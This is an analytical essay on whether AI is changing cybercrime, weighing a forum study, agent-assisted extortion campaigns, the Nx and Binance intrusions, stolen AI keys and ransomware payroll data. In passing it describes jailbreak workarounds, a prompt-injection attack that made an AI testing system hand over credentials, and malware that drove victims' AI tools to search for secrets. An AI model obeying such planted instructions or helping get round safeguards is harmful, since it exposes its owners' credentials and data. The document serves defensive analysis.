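Making more things to sell did not reliably bring in more money. People who made e-books with chatbots talked of earning a few hundred dollars a week. One forum member predicted that if 5,000 people tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. From January 2026, the researchers repeatedly found threads in which someone announced a finished program built with AI and then complained that nobody would pay for it.

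This is the study's best evidence for the bottleneck theory, because the technical step became easy but earnings didn't rise to match. But it mostly concerns software, spam and small frauds, where thousands of competitors can offer the same thing. Stolen company data is different. Penfold's order system has one obvious buyer, Penfold itself, and the criminal who has locked it faces no competition for the sale. The difficulty is whether Penfold will pay, and unsold apps are weak evidence about that.

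### The first half of 2026

The turning point came in January 2026, when criminals began to adopt Claude widely for coding, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Forum members started to advertise and request skill in using AI, but they still used AI mainly for ordinary programming. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and more people reported AI-built projects that had become hard to maintain. Some forum members used agents, mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots. Scammers exploited the demand by selling access to Claude that they didn't have.

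Forum members also worried that AI would take their jobs. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that the security company Sophos found the same fear in its own analysis of underground forums. Some of these jobs are legal. According to the University of Edinburgh, many forum members have day jobs in IT, and losing those jobs could push them further into crime. AI could then increase the number of skilled criminals without helping any of them break into computers.

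### Safeguards as friction

The researchers are severe critics of the AI industry, but they found "compelling evidence" that safeguards work. From late 2024, forum members complained that workarounds for the safeguards on mainstream models had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to running open-weight models on their own machines, where a workaround keeps working. Those models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse results.

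A safeguard that criminals can get around may still take up a lot of their time. If each workaround lasts one working week, and a criminal spends a day of that week finding the next one, he loses a fifth of his working time. That is a nuisance for a ransomware affiliate but a serious problem for someone earning $300 a week from spam. The researchers suggest tracking what sellers charge for services that depend on evading safeguards, because rising prices would suggest that the safeguards are working.

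The evidence is biased, because people who have found a reliable workaround have no reason to complain. Many criminals don't need a workaround, since a request for help with a website or a spreadsheet looks innocent. Safeguards also did not stop the operators of autumn 2026, who used mainstream models. The people safeguards hinder most seem to be those who were least likely to succeed anyway.

### A gang in a box, or a modest aid

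Hughes and colleagues define two extreme futures. They call the first the Stand-Alone Complex, after a Japanese science-fiction series. In it, criminals can buy a packaged gang, a set of agents that does the work now divided among brokers, affiliates and others, and run it for passive income. People would still have work because the tools would be unreliable and defenders would fight back, but the criminal economy would change as much as it did when criminals began selling cybercrime as a service.

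The other future is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program to a model and accepting what it writes. In it, the trade is organised as it is now, but skilled criminals become somewhat more productive. Beginners find it easier to start, and they produce a glut of fragile software they don't understand.

The researchers see elements of both but think the evidence is much closer to vibercrime. They find "glimmers" of the Stand-Alone Complex only in large bot operations that make tiny profits from advertising and social media. They conclude that AI has mostly become part of developments already under way, and they advise industry and the police not to panic.

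Hughes and colleagues changed their wording as their data grew. In the abstract of the version for a June 2026 conference, they wrote that criminals were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for coding specific to cybercrime, and that even complaints about vibercriminals might overstate the disruption. The extended version drops both remarks and describes "an intensification and scaling" of cybercrime as a service. This is still far from Anthropic's view, but it is a noticeable change over a few months.

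The September 2026 campaign falls somewhere between the two futures. Its agents needed about as little supervision as a packaged gang would, but the campaign has no known income, and a packaged gang that makes no money does only the technical part of a gang's work.

### What silence on the forums is worth

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, so the study misses invitation-only groups and people who talk only in private. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that when a criminal method works, other people usually start selling it, adapting it or charging for help with it, and some of that trade reaches the open forums. By July 2026 they had found no such market for AI in intrusion, and they infer that AI had not disrupted intrusion.

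How strongly the forums' silence suggests that AI is useless for intrusion depends on how likely they would be to stay silent if AI were useful. Suppose someone starts at a 50% probability that AI is useless, and thinks the forums would stay silent 90% of the time if it were useless and 20% of the time if it were useful. The silence then raises that probability to 82% (0.9 divided by 1.1). If the 20% should be 60%, the probability rises only to 60% (0.9 divided by 1.5).

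The 20% figure is probably too low, mainly because nobody needs to sell what criminals can get elsewhere. Cairn, the program behind the September campaign, is free. The researchers also found that forum members who asked for web bots were told to use a legitimate company's agent. Criminals do have to pay for access to the models, and the study found a lively trade in it. ReliaQuest, a security company, similarly says the underground market sells access more than innovation because attack tools built on AI are expensive to make and still unreliable.

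Open forums may also miss AI use within closed groups. Europol reports that ransomware services offer AI tools to their affiliates, which is a trade in AI for intrusion between people who already do business together. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is unclear whether all underground markets matter equally to real attacks. A forum full of advice on spam websites may be a poor place to look for ransomware affiliates.

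At least one attacker, the 2025 extortionist, clearly succeeded during the study period, but no visible trade in the method followed. Hughes and colleagues know of such cases and treat them as exceptions, which was reasonable at the time. Still, some people could be doing very well without any sign of it on the forums.

The study's data end on 10 July 2026, before the three campaigns that best support Anthropic's view. The study is good evidence that chatbots did not turn many beginners into intruders between 2022 and 2025, but it provides little evidence about agents in the autumn of 2026.

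Since the summer, security companies have reported a good deal of trade in AI crime tools, which the argument assumes is absent. Antipov (2026), in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, describes research by the company Trellix on AI attack tools that criminals sell by subscription. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums and a 67% rise in talk about AI agents. Some of this predates the end of the study. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web in early June, on the word of Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon. Either Halcyon looked in different places from the study or it was less strict about what counts as an AI tool.

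*AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company Flashpoint counted more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. That is over a fifth of the number of posts CrimeBB has collected on all subjects in more than 15 years. Hughes and colleagues never counted more than 100 threads a month within their AI topics. Their count is probably too low, because their method left 43.7% of the threads on known AI boards unsorted, but no plausible correction would explain so large a difference. Flashpoint must be using a much broader definition.

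A trade in tools doesn't show that they work, either. Sellers of dark AI found plenty of interest in 2023, and some still sell it. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) describes sellers who pass off ordinary models to novices as hacking software, typically for a subscription of $20 to $50. Sandle's *AI-as-a-service* (2026) describes a market in shared prompts, tools and access. That is more sharing than Hughes and colleagues saw, but its purpose is to expand existing kinds of fraud.

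The newest forum study still finds little talk of AI near the point where criminals get paid. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides discussions of fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, into its own six stages. Most of the AI discussion concerns capability, an early stage. Carrying out the fraud and extracting the money together account for only 8 of more than 1,000 AI events, and AI first came up in those two stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the idea that AI makes preparation easier without relieving the bottleneck. It would also fit a forum whose members discuss their tools more openly than their thefts.

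## The case that agents on victims' machines are the larger danger

The first two views concern criminals' own use of AI, while the third concerns the agents that their victims have installed. Organisations have given these agents passwords, files and permission to act. An intruder who takes control of an agent can use all of these, even if the intruder is a beginner with no AI of their own.

In the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the forum study, the researchers warn that poorly secured agents could expose their owners to "catastrophic new attacks". They also worry about insecure products that legitimate companies have built with AI-written code. These concerns are consistent with their view that AI has done little for criminals. If most criminals could already get technical skill, making it easier to get changes little, but a large new supply of easy victims could still make a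 large difference.

Criminals could have both better tools and easier targets. Agents on victims' machines are the larger danger only if hijacking them gives criminals something they couldn't get as easily from stolen passwords or from agents of their own.

### What an intruder inherits

An affiliate who breaks into the computer of Penfold's bookkeeper would normally have to work out where the firm keeps its customer accounts and how it pays its bills. The bookkeeper's AI assistant already has access to both, so the affiliate can skip much of the search. Penfold also pays for the assistant's computing. The assistant opens many files on an ordinary day, so nobody is likely to notice if it opens more.

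MITRE D3FEND counts AI-driven browsers and agents that operate a whole computer as local agents, and warns that they often have broad permissions to run commands and manage credentials. MITRE's *AI Agent*, a related entry, covers intruders who use a victim's agent for command and control, the channel for sending orders to a machine they have broken into. Intruders usually have to install a program for this, and security software looks for such programs. An agent that can reach the internet and run commands could be used instead. Both entries describe what attackers may do without indicating how often they do it.

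A hijacked assistant's search saves an attacker less if the attacker already has an agent. In the earlier example, the attacker's own agents had cut the labour cost from $1,680 to $168, so Penfold's assistant could save only the remaining $168. An affiliate without an agent might save ten times as much. To this extent the first and third views compete, because better criminal agents leave less work for a hijacked one.

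Access, unlike savings on labour, changes the chance that an attempt reaches something valuable. Suppose the assistant's permissions raise that chance by a fifth, from 54% to about 65%. The expected profit from a victim who would pay $12,000 then rises from $941 to $1,667. Eliminating the remaining $168 of labour would instead raise it only to $1,109. The one-fifth increase is a made-up figure, but even a modest gain in access can matter more to an attacker than eliminating the remaining labour.

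The resemblance to normal use is harder to price. It should help intruders just as legitimate administrators' software does, because a firm can't simply block a program its staff use all day. But an agent may also keep a log of its instructions and actions, which defenders can examine. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) recommends monitoring these logs and watching AI tools as closely as administrators' command-line tools. That could help a large company catch an intruder sooner, but Penfold has nobody to read the logs.

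### Loot, computing power and cover

Criminals can also profit from a victim's AI without tampering with the agent, by stealing the API key that gives access to the victim's paid account. Anthropic says a thief can sell the key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or use it to conceal their identity, because the provider attributes the activity to the owner.

The resale market is well organised. Brokers supply stolen keys to unauthorised resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out and then replace it. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but sold its customers access to a different model. The software those customers installed also stole their Anthropic credentials for the group to sell to other resellers.

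These thieves can find many leaked secrets, meaning passwords and keys that people have exposed by accident. SC Media reports that eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret in 2025 were related to AI, according to research by the security company GitGuardian. Leaks of keys for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many different models, rose 48-fold in a year. GitGuardian also found more than 24,000 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Owners are slow to cancel leaked secrets, and 64% of those exposed in 2022 still worked in 2025.

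Free computing matters most to criminals who attack in bulk. In the September campaign against online shops, a breach cost roughly $50 in model use and perhaps $81 in the operator's time, so a stolen key would have cut the total by 38%. The same $50 would be less than 2% of the cost of a $2,688 ransomware attempt.

Stolen keys may help an attacker more by hiding their activity than by supplying computing. The French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations in the spring of 2026 ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the campaign's traffic mixed with the owners' traffic. If a provider cancels a stolen key, it cuts off a paying customer, and the attacker moves on to the next key. Anthropic still found the activist, so stolen keys don't hide an attacker completely.

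None of this requires an agent on the victim's machine, though. An organisation that adopts AI gains a new kind of credential, which criminals steal by the same methods they have long used for other credentials.

Another of Anthropic's cases comes closer to the third view. The Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel-booking companies turned to the AI industry and planted instructions where an AI company's automated testing system would process them. The system followed the instructions and handed over the credentials it held, including keys for several AI providers. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text from an outsider as an order from its owner. The criminal then used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal was trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen approaches all failed.

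### The Nx theft of August 2025

Developers worldwide use Nx, a set of tools for building software, and many update it automatically. According to Google Cloud, an unknown group inserted malicious code into Nx on 24 August 2025. The security company Wiz started responding when the news broke two days later, as it recounts in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. The code collected tokens and other secrets from developers' machines and posted them publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. If it found an AI tool on a machine, it tried to use the tool to look for more files worth stealing.

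TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports more than 20,000 stolen files and over 1,700 affected users. The attackers also used the stolen credentials to make at least 6,700 private code repositories public.

*The s1ngularity attack* (2025), by the identity-security company Okta, calls the incident one of the first attacks to use local AI agents to steal credentials. Okta considers this a worrying step beyond ordinary scripts, because the attackers could use the problem-solving abilities of AI tools that the victims had already installed.

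The AI tools on victims' machines contributed less to the attack than their abilities suggest. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) reports Wiz's finding that about half of the compromised systems had at least one AI tool, and that stealing data through these tools worked less than 25% of the time because they rejected suspicious requests. If the 25% refers to machines that had a tool, then fewer than one in eight compromised machines lost data this way. The malware's conventional code could steal tokens without AI.

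The refusals complicate the third view, because a model's safeguards can protect the person whose machine it runs on, even from an intruder already on that machine. A firm that runs a poorly guarded open-weight model loses some of this protection. The Nx figures are also more than a year old, and the tools and the attackers have improved since.

Google Cloud describes an intrusion at one company that began when an employee's code editor updated its Nx add-on. The malware took the employee's GitHub token and tried to use the AI tool on the machine to list useful files. Two days later, a second group began exploring the company's code storage, where it found another set of credentials that led to the company's cloud systems. It had full administrative control of those systems less than 72 hours after the first theft. The group took files, shut down production servers and databases, and made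 the company's internal code public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed the intruders.

The intruders needed the stolen token and an automated account with far too many permissions, including the power to create new administrators, but the AI tool was not essential. Google Cloud thinks narrower permissions would have significantly delayed the attack or stopped it. The second group took about a day to take over the cloud. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who also started from a single token but brought an agent, took about three hours in all. The two victims were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the attacker's agents mattered more than the victim's.

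Datadog Security Labs' *learnings from recent npm compromises* describes Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that spread through software packages three weeks after the Nx theft. Its operators, probably the group behind that theft, got into more projects using stolen tokens that people hadn't replaced.

### What Google saw in 2026

In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported on malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent that can run programs and open files on its user's computer. Such an add-on can use the access the owner has given the agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) points out that the add-ons are easy to make and distribute, which could attract many kinds of criminals. VirusTotal now scans everything published in OpenClaw's marketplace.

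The next case was clearly connected to ordinary extortion. In late March a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for planting malicious code in several widely used programs. One was LiteLLM, which connects a company's software to many AI services and often holds the keys to them. Trend Micro says that engineers noticed the problem on 24 March, when their production systems began to fail, and that LiteLLM gets 3.4 million downloads a day. The number of users is presumably much smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. TeamPCP stole cloud credentials and made money from them by working with ransomware and extortion groups.

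TeamPCP was therefore doing the work of an initial access broker, but at a scale that would be hard to reach by sorting through passwords one firm at a time, and it did not need a hijacked agent to do so. It also obtained valuable credentials by using similar methods on Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM was an attractive target because so many companies had adopted AI, but TeamPCP used it to collect secrets.

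Google's analysts warned in May that someone with access to an organisation's AI systems could use them to find and steal sensitive information, or to move deeper into its network. They presented this as a possibility, but they had already seen a case where the attacker supplies the agent. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns the next tap or swipe. Google has disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps in its official store that contain it.

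A larger attack followed the same pattern. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an apparently profit-driven attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud and set up a team of agents around an AI coding chatbot. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Their traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, so it would have looked legitimate to anyone they contacted. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google's September findings also cover the theft of paid AI services and cloud computing.

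In that attack, the victim provided the cover but had not installed the agents. An attacker who can bring an agent doesn't need the victim to have a useful one, so the attack is better evidence for Anthropic's view than for the third.

### Binance, October 2026

The strongest and largest case for the third view is the Binance theft. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, using one of its internal AI tools as part of the attack.

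The operation took five months, according to Binance's incident report (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance discovered the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, posing as a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they sent a coding test that contained malware.

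On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious program against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and then moved on to others. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

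Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the new element. The other steps used established methods such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and "none of it required a model". Segal also says this is the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but Segal gains nothing obvious from stressing the internal AI tool.

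The use of the AI tool was new, but not necessarily important. The attackers had spent months studying the wallet team and were already on one engineer's computer. They might well have reached the other two by conventional means, perhaps more slowly or with a greater risk of detection. The tool helped at one stage, and the theft itself depended on stolen credentials and access to the transfer service.

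The Binance theft also differed from commodity intrusion. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea has denied it. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that American authorities had previously linked the group's campaign to large cryptocurrency thefts meant to raise money for the North Korean government. Attackers expecting billions can spend five months on one company, but an affiliate hoping to get $12,000 from Penfold can't, and would benefit from hijacking Penfold's assistant only if it took very little time.

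### How many machines have agents

The size of the danger depends on how many workplaces run agents and what those agents can reach. Wiz's figure of about half is a rough guide to the share of developers' machines that had agents in August 2025. It covers only systems that the Nx malware infected, and developers took up AI tools earlier than most people, so the share at a business such as a tile wholesaler was presumably much lower. Both shares have probably risen since.

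An agent that runs under a developer's account can often open whatever the developer can, so the secrets stored on the machine give some idea of what the agent could access. After a second wave of Shai-Hulud in late 2025, GitGuardian found that 44% of the compromised machines held more than ten secrets. SC Media reports that GitGuardian identified 33,185 different secrets across the whole attack, and that 3,760 of them, about 11%, still worked when GitGuardian checked.

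If the two sets of machines were similar, and having an AI tool made no difference to the number of secrets, about 22% of developers' machines would have had both a tool and more than ten secrets. That is a lot of exposed machines, though most of the secrets may have been useless. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the tools could have opened those secrets without asking the machines' owners for permission.

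### When the intruder already controls the machine

An intruder with full control of the bookkeeper's computer can read the files, copy the saved passwords and use any website on which the bookkeeper is still logged in. Penfold's assistant can do these things only because the bookkeeper can. Hijacking it might save the intruder some searching, but it wouldn't give the intruder access to anything new. The Nx thieves already had this kind of control, which may be why the AI tools helped them so little.

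A hijacked agent is worth more to an intruder when it can reach systems beyond the machine the intruder controls. A company might run one agent on a central server and connect it to every department's files, giving it more access than any single employee has. Something like this may have happened at Binance, where the attackers used one engineer's computer and the AI tool to reach two other people's systems. But automated accounts with excessive permissions caused the same problem before companies had agents, and most of the damage to the Nx victim that Google Cloud describes was done through one of these accounts.

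Agents also create a new risk when outsiders can influence them without controlling the machine. The AI company's testing system leaked its keys because it processed text from an attacker. Penfold's assistant reads incoming mail, which anyone can send. If a message could make the assistant forward customer records, the attacker would not need a stolen password or an initial access broker. Such an attack comes closest to those requiring "little effort or skill" that the forum researchers warn about. Restricting what the assistant may do would limit the damage.

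The researchers' own evidence gives their warning little support so far, since the forum study found no practical discussion of such abuse. If that lack of discussion counts against the first view, it should count against this one too. The researchers can reasonably answer that criminals had little reason to discuss attacking workplace agents until enough workplaces had them. But the warning is then a forecast, whereas Anthropic can point to criminals who have already used their own agents to steal data and extort companies.

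## What skilled intrusion work cost before agents

The Penfold Tiles example assumed that labour made up 40% of the cost of an attempt, or $1,680 out of $4,200. That share limits how much agents can save. Evidence on the real share comes from the leaked internal chats of two large ransomware gangs and from researchers' data on dark-web markets going back to 2011. On this evidence, 40% was probably too low, although much of the labour was dull and not especially skilled.

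### Specialists on commission

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) divides criminal businesses into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell other criminals what they need. Its main example is a spammer who advertises fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts in bulk from a seller who pays for phone numbers and for workers to solve CAPTCHAs. Other people supply the web address and the hosting. An affiliate programme takes the orders, processes the cards, arranges delivery and pays the spammer a commission on each sale, so the spammer needs very little skill beyond advertising.

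Ransomware has much the same structure. Access brokers and toolmakers run support centres, extortion is the profit centre, and the affiliate who attacks Penfold works on commission. An affiliate programme may take on hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom bring in nothing, but this costs it little because it pays only for results. Affiliates bear the losses from their own failures, mostly in unpaid time, so much criminal labour never appears in anyone's accounts.

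A ransomware affiliate has a much bigger job than the handbag spammer. Affiliates typically choose the victims, move through the network, run the ransomware and negotiate, according to *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023). They can reduce this work by buying parts of it from others, but only if someone sells those parts, and Thomas and colleagues left open how widely criminals bought them.

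### Six years of dark-web listings

Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, examined whether parts of cybercrime had become commodities, meaning products for which one seller's version is as good as another's. They started from the economics of whether a business makes something itself or buys it. Strangers can easily trade commodities, and dark-web markets suit such sales because they have customer reviews and hold the buyer's money until delivery. If some part of cybercrime had become a commodity, it should have turned up there. Work specific to one buyer or victim needs more trust, so criminals would arrange it privately or do it themselves.

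The researchers used data from eight markets between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. After they filtered out most of the drug listings, 44,060 listings remained. They labelled 1,500 by hand and trained a program to sort the rest, which it did correctly about three quarters of the time. Ten of the categories covered things that criminals buy to commit further crimes. The researchers couldn't see sales, so they estimated revenue by multiplying the number of customer reviews by the price at the time. This gives a low estimate because many buyers leave no review.

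| Category, 2011–2017 | Listings | Estimated revenue | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out, largely stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,318 | $14.85 |
| Websites, proxies and compromised servers | 664 | $286,405 | $8.72 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 | $5.45 |
| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 | $5.26 |
| Remote-access tools | 105 | $16,070 | $5.41 |

Cash-out accounted for 93% of the revenue in the ten categories. The rest brought in about $610,000 in six years. The researchers found nobody offering customer service for extortion victims, and none of their categories covers the work of navigating a company's network. That work would be hard to buy from a stranger, since the seller can't know how long it will take and the buyer can't judge it until it is finished.

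Van Wegberg and colleagues infer that some critical parts of ransomware work remained hard to outsource. The FBI put ransomware income at over $1 billion in 2016, while the markets sold only about $2 million worth of criminal components that year. If a newcomer could have assembled a ransomware business from $5 components, such profits should have attracted many others, and component sales should have soared. Sales grew, but not nearly that fast.

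This counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' view, in which criminals could already buy whatever skill they lacked. They could buy tools, but tools apparently weren't enough. The evidence has a large gap, however. Ransomware groups recruit affiliates directly, and much of the Russian-speaking trade happens on forums. *Plug and Prey?* leaves out forums, which Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán (2021) describe as an important channel between suppliers and customers in *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum*. The markets also carried 6,310 custom listings, each meant for one buyer, which took in another $5.8 million and included some criminal services.

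### Conti's payroll

Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of its day, gives a better view of the labour. In February 2022 it declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian security researcher responded by leaking more than 168,000 of its messages. KELA (2022), a company that monitors criminal markets, found that Conti had teams of hackers, coders, testers, negotiators, IT support staff and human resources staff. Others took programs apart to see how they worked, disguised malware, or gathered information from public sources. Conti bought access from brokers but did most other work itself.

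Conti paid most employees $1,000 to $2,000 a month, in bitcoin on the 1st and the 15th, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Mango, a middle manager, complained to the boss, Stern, that forum users had mocked a job advert offering $2,000, saying it was recruiting "galley slaves". Mango countered that some good coders made $5,000 to $10,000.

Gray and colleagues reproduce Mango's monthly salary budget:

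| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Public-source intelligence | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |

The total comes to $146,294 for 81 people, or $1,806 each. Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns* gives the security company Secureworks' estimate of 81 people at an average of $1,800. That is so close that it almost certainly comes from the same message and shouldn't count as separate evidence. The article also puts the average Russian household's income at about $540 a month, so Conti paid well by local standards.

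The reverse engineers, who take other people's programs apart, had one of the most technical jobs in the budget and some of the lowest pay. The people who collected public information cost 50% more. Conti also advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and some recruits didn't know they were working for criminals. The legal job market evidently supplied most of the skills Conti needed quite cheaply, which supports Hughes and colleagues.

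But Mango's budget covers development and infrastructure, not the teams that broke into companies, and what those intruders earned is unknown. Conti does seem to have been short of them. In May 2021, when the whole salaried staff was probably well under 100, Stern wanted to hire 100 more people and send most of them to the hacking teams to attack more companies. In November the group advertised openly for intruders on a criminal forum. Stern presumably thought that a lack of people was limiting income, and the hiring plan is the best evidence in the chats for Anthropic's view.

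### From payroll to labour's share

To estimate Conti's total spending, Gray and colleagues labelled each of the 666 bitcoin addresses in the leak by its purpose and traced payments through bitcoin's public records. They found about $31.2 million in expenses. Salaries accounted for $21.9 million, and another $5.4 million went to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements. Labour therefore made up between 70% and 88% of the spending they could trace.

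The totals are less certain than the percentages make them appear. At $146,294 a month, Mango's people would have cost about $2.9 million over the 20 months of chats, or 13% of the salaries. Other teams and the bosses must account for the rest, unless some of the addresses also received money that wasn't pay. Threatpost reported an estimate by the security company BreachQuest that spending on salaries, bonuses, tools and services was about $6 million in 13 months, or roughly $460,000 a month. Gray and colleagues' figure is $1.56 million a month. This threefold difference doesn't settle the labour share, but it is a reason not to rely on the difference between 70% and 80%.

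It is harder to say how much of the labour was skilled. Krebs on Security describes the staff as mostly low-level coders and testers. The reverse-engineering and research teams, whose work clearly required training, took about a quarter of Mango's budget. That share is best read as a minimum, because the main team must have included some skilled people and the budget omits the intruders.

Servers and subscriptions cost very little compared with Conti's payroll, which was in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. An employee called Carter once asked for $960 to cover two weeks of renewals. Conti was bad at paying these bills. Several times, somebody forgot to renew a web address and the gang lost control of infected computers, each a possible source of ransom.

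### Black Basta

The second large leak is more recent but contains less information about money. According to Communications of the ACM, chats from the ransomware gang Black Basta appeared online on 11 February 2025 and covered the year to September 2024. The person who claimed responsibility for the leak was angry that the gang had attacked Russian financial institutions.

Black Basta, like Conti, was run like a workplace. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* reports that its leader, called Tramp, visited the gang's two offices and that almost all activity stopped during holidays. The second most active member, Lapa, was a senior intruder who wrote mostly about access to victims' networks. The gang also used outside intruders. DomainTools' *Hacked Chats & Telecom Takedowns* (2025) reports that members complained of low pay and bad leadership, but their actual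 pay is unknown. At Conti, someone using the name Tramp had received at least $1.2 million, the most that Gray and colleagues traced to any one member.

Two details in the chats concern costs other than wages. Someone offered the gang a private loader, a program that installs other malware, for $84,000 a month, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*. That would have paid more than 46 of Mango's workers, and it is about 15,000 times the median price of malware on the dark-web markets. It was only an offer, and the price may have been unrealistic, but the gap suggests that a cheap tool anyone could buy was no substitute for one that few others had. *Black Basta exposed* (2025) adds that a key member claimed to have escaped the police in mid-2024 with help from influential people. If that is true, the gang's costs included protection, which no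 AI agent can supply.

### Dull work and high turnover

Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who run booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee, and read forum posts about similar work. They found that the work was mostly tedious. Operators replace servers, answer customers, deal with complaints and set everything up again after a hosting company shuts it down. Forum moderators often earned around $20 a month. The work brought little status, because nobody notices it until something breaks, and people drifted away when they got bored. In *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post about the published version of the study, the researchers say that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the courts.

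Conti had the same trouble, though extorting a company is much more complex than running a booter. An employee called Bentley told a new hire that the work was "not difficult, but monotonous". About every four hours, the new hire had to check whether antivirus software detected the gang's malware and pass the failures to a colleague. Staff complained of working for days without a break while managers ignored requests for time off. Many left, and the gang had to keep recruiting.

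A wage of $1,800 understates what a worker cost. Somebody had to find replacements, interview them and sometimes keep pretending that the job was legal. Staff and affiliates were also a security risk. In August 2021 a disgruntled Conti affiliate published the group's internal training materials.

Besides skill, criminals were short of people willing to do dull work. Collier and colleagues report a shortage of competent people willing to manage booters' servers, though they describe most of this work as low-skilled. Criminals hadn't automated it, partly because many didn't know how and partly because each shutdown changed what they had to do. Hughes and colleagues similarly treat the need to automate boring logistics as a key barrier to growth. So even on the sceptics' account, an agent that is good only at dull work could matter a great deal.

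Bentley's job is the clearest example. Conti paid Bentley's team to test and rebuild malware around the clock, and agents did almost exactly the same work in the Midnight Blizzard case.

### Why asking prices mislead

Prices on criminal markets are not an easy way to fill the gaps in the payroll evidence, as Herley and Florêncio explain in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). They start with stolen card numbers, which sold for about a dollar when each could supposedly yield hundreds. Nobody would sell a working claim on $2,000 for 50 cents if they had a better option.

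Criminal markets share a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in the market for used cars. A seller knows whether a car is bad but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stay away, which lowers the average quality. The problem is extreme in criminal markets because some sellers, known as rippers, take the money and deliver nothing. A seller can also sell the same password several times, and a buyer has nowhere to complain.

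Herley and Florêncio call the result a tax on every purchase, and they illustrate it with stolen cards. Suppose a genuine card number would yield $350, but banks stop 90% of the fraud, leaving $35. If numbers sell for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money, the share $q$ of sales made by rippers follows from:

$$35(1-q) - 3.50 = 3.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.8$$

For every 1,000 numbers, rippers would take $2,800 and honest sellers $700. The inputs are guesses, so the 80% is only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies to network access. If half the sellers are rippers, a buyer has to pay twice on average to get access that works, so access advertised at $500 costs an average of $1,000. If 80% are rippers, it costs $2,500.

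Advertised prices can therefore understate what a newcomer pays and greatly overstate what sellers earn. The security company Symantec added up $163 million in asking prices for card data and estimated the potential fraud at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed that a quarter of the cards were sold and that buyers doubled their money, which put the fraud at $82 million. They thought even that estimate was high.

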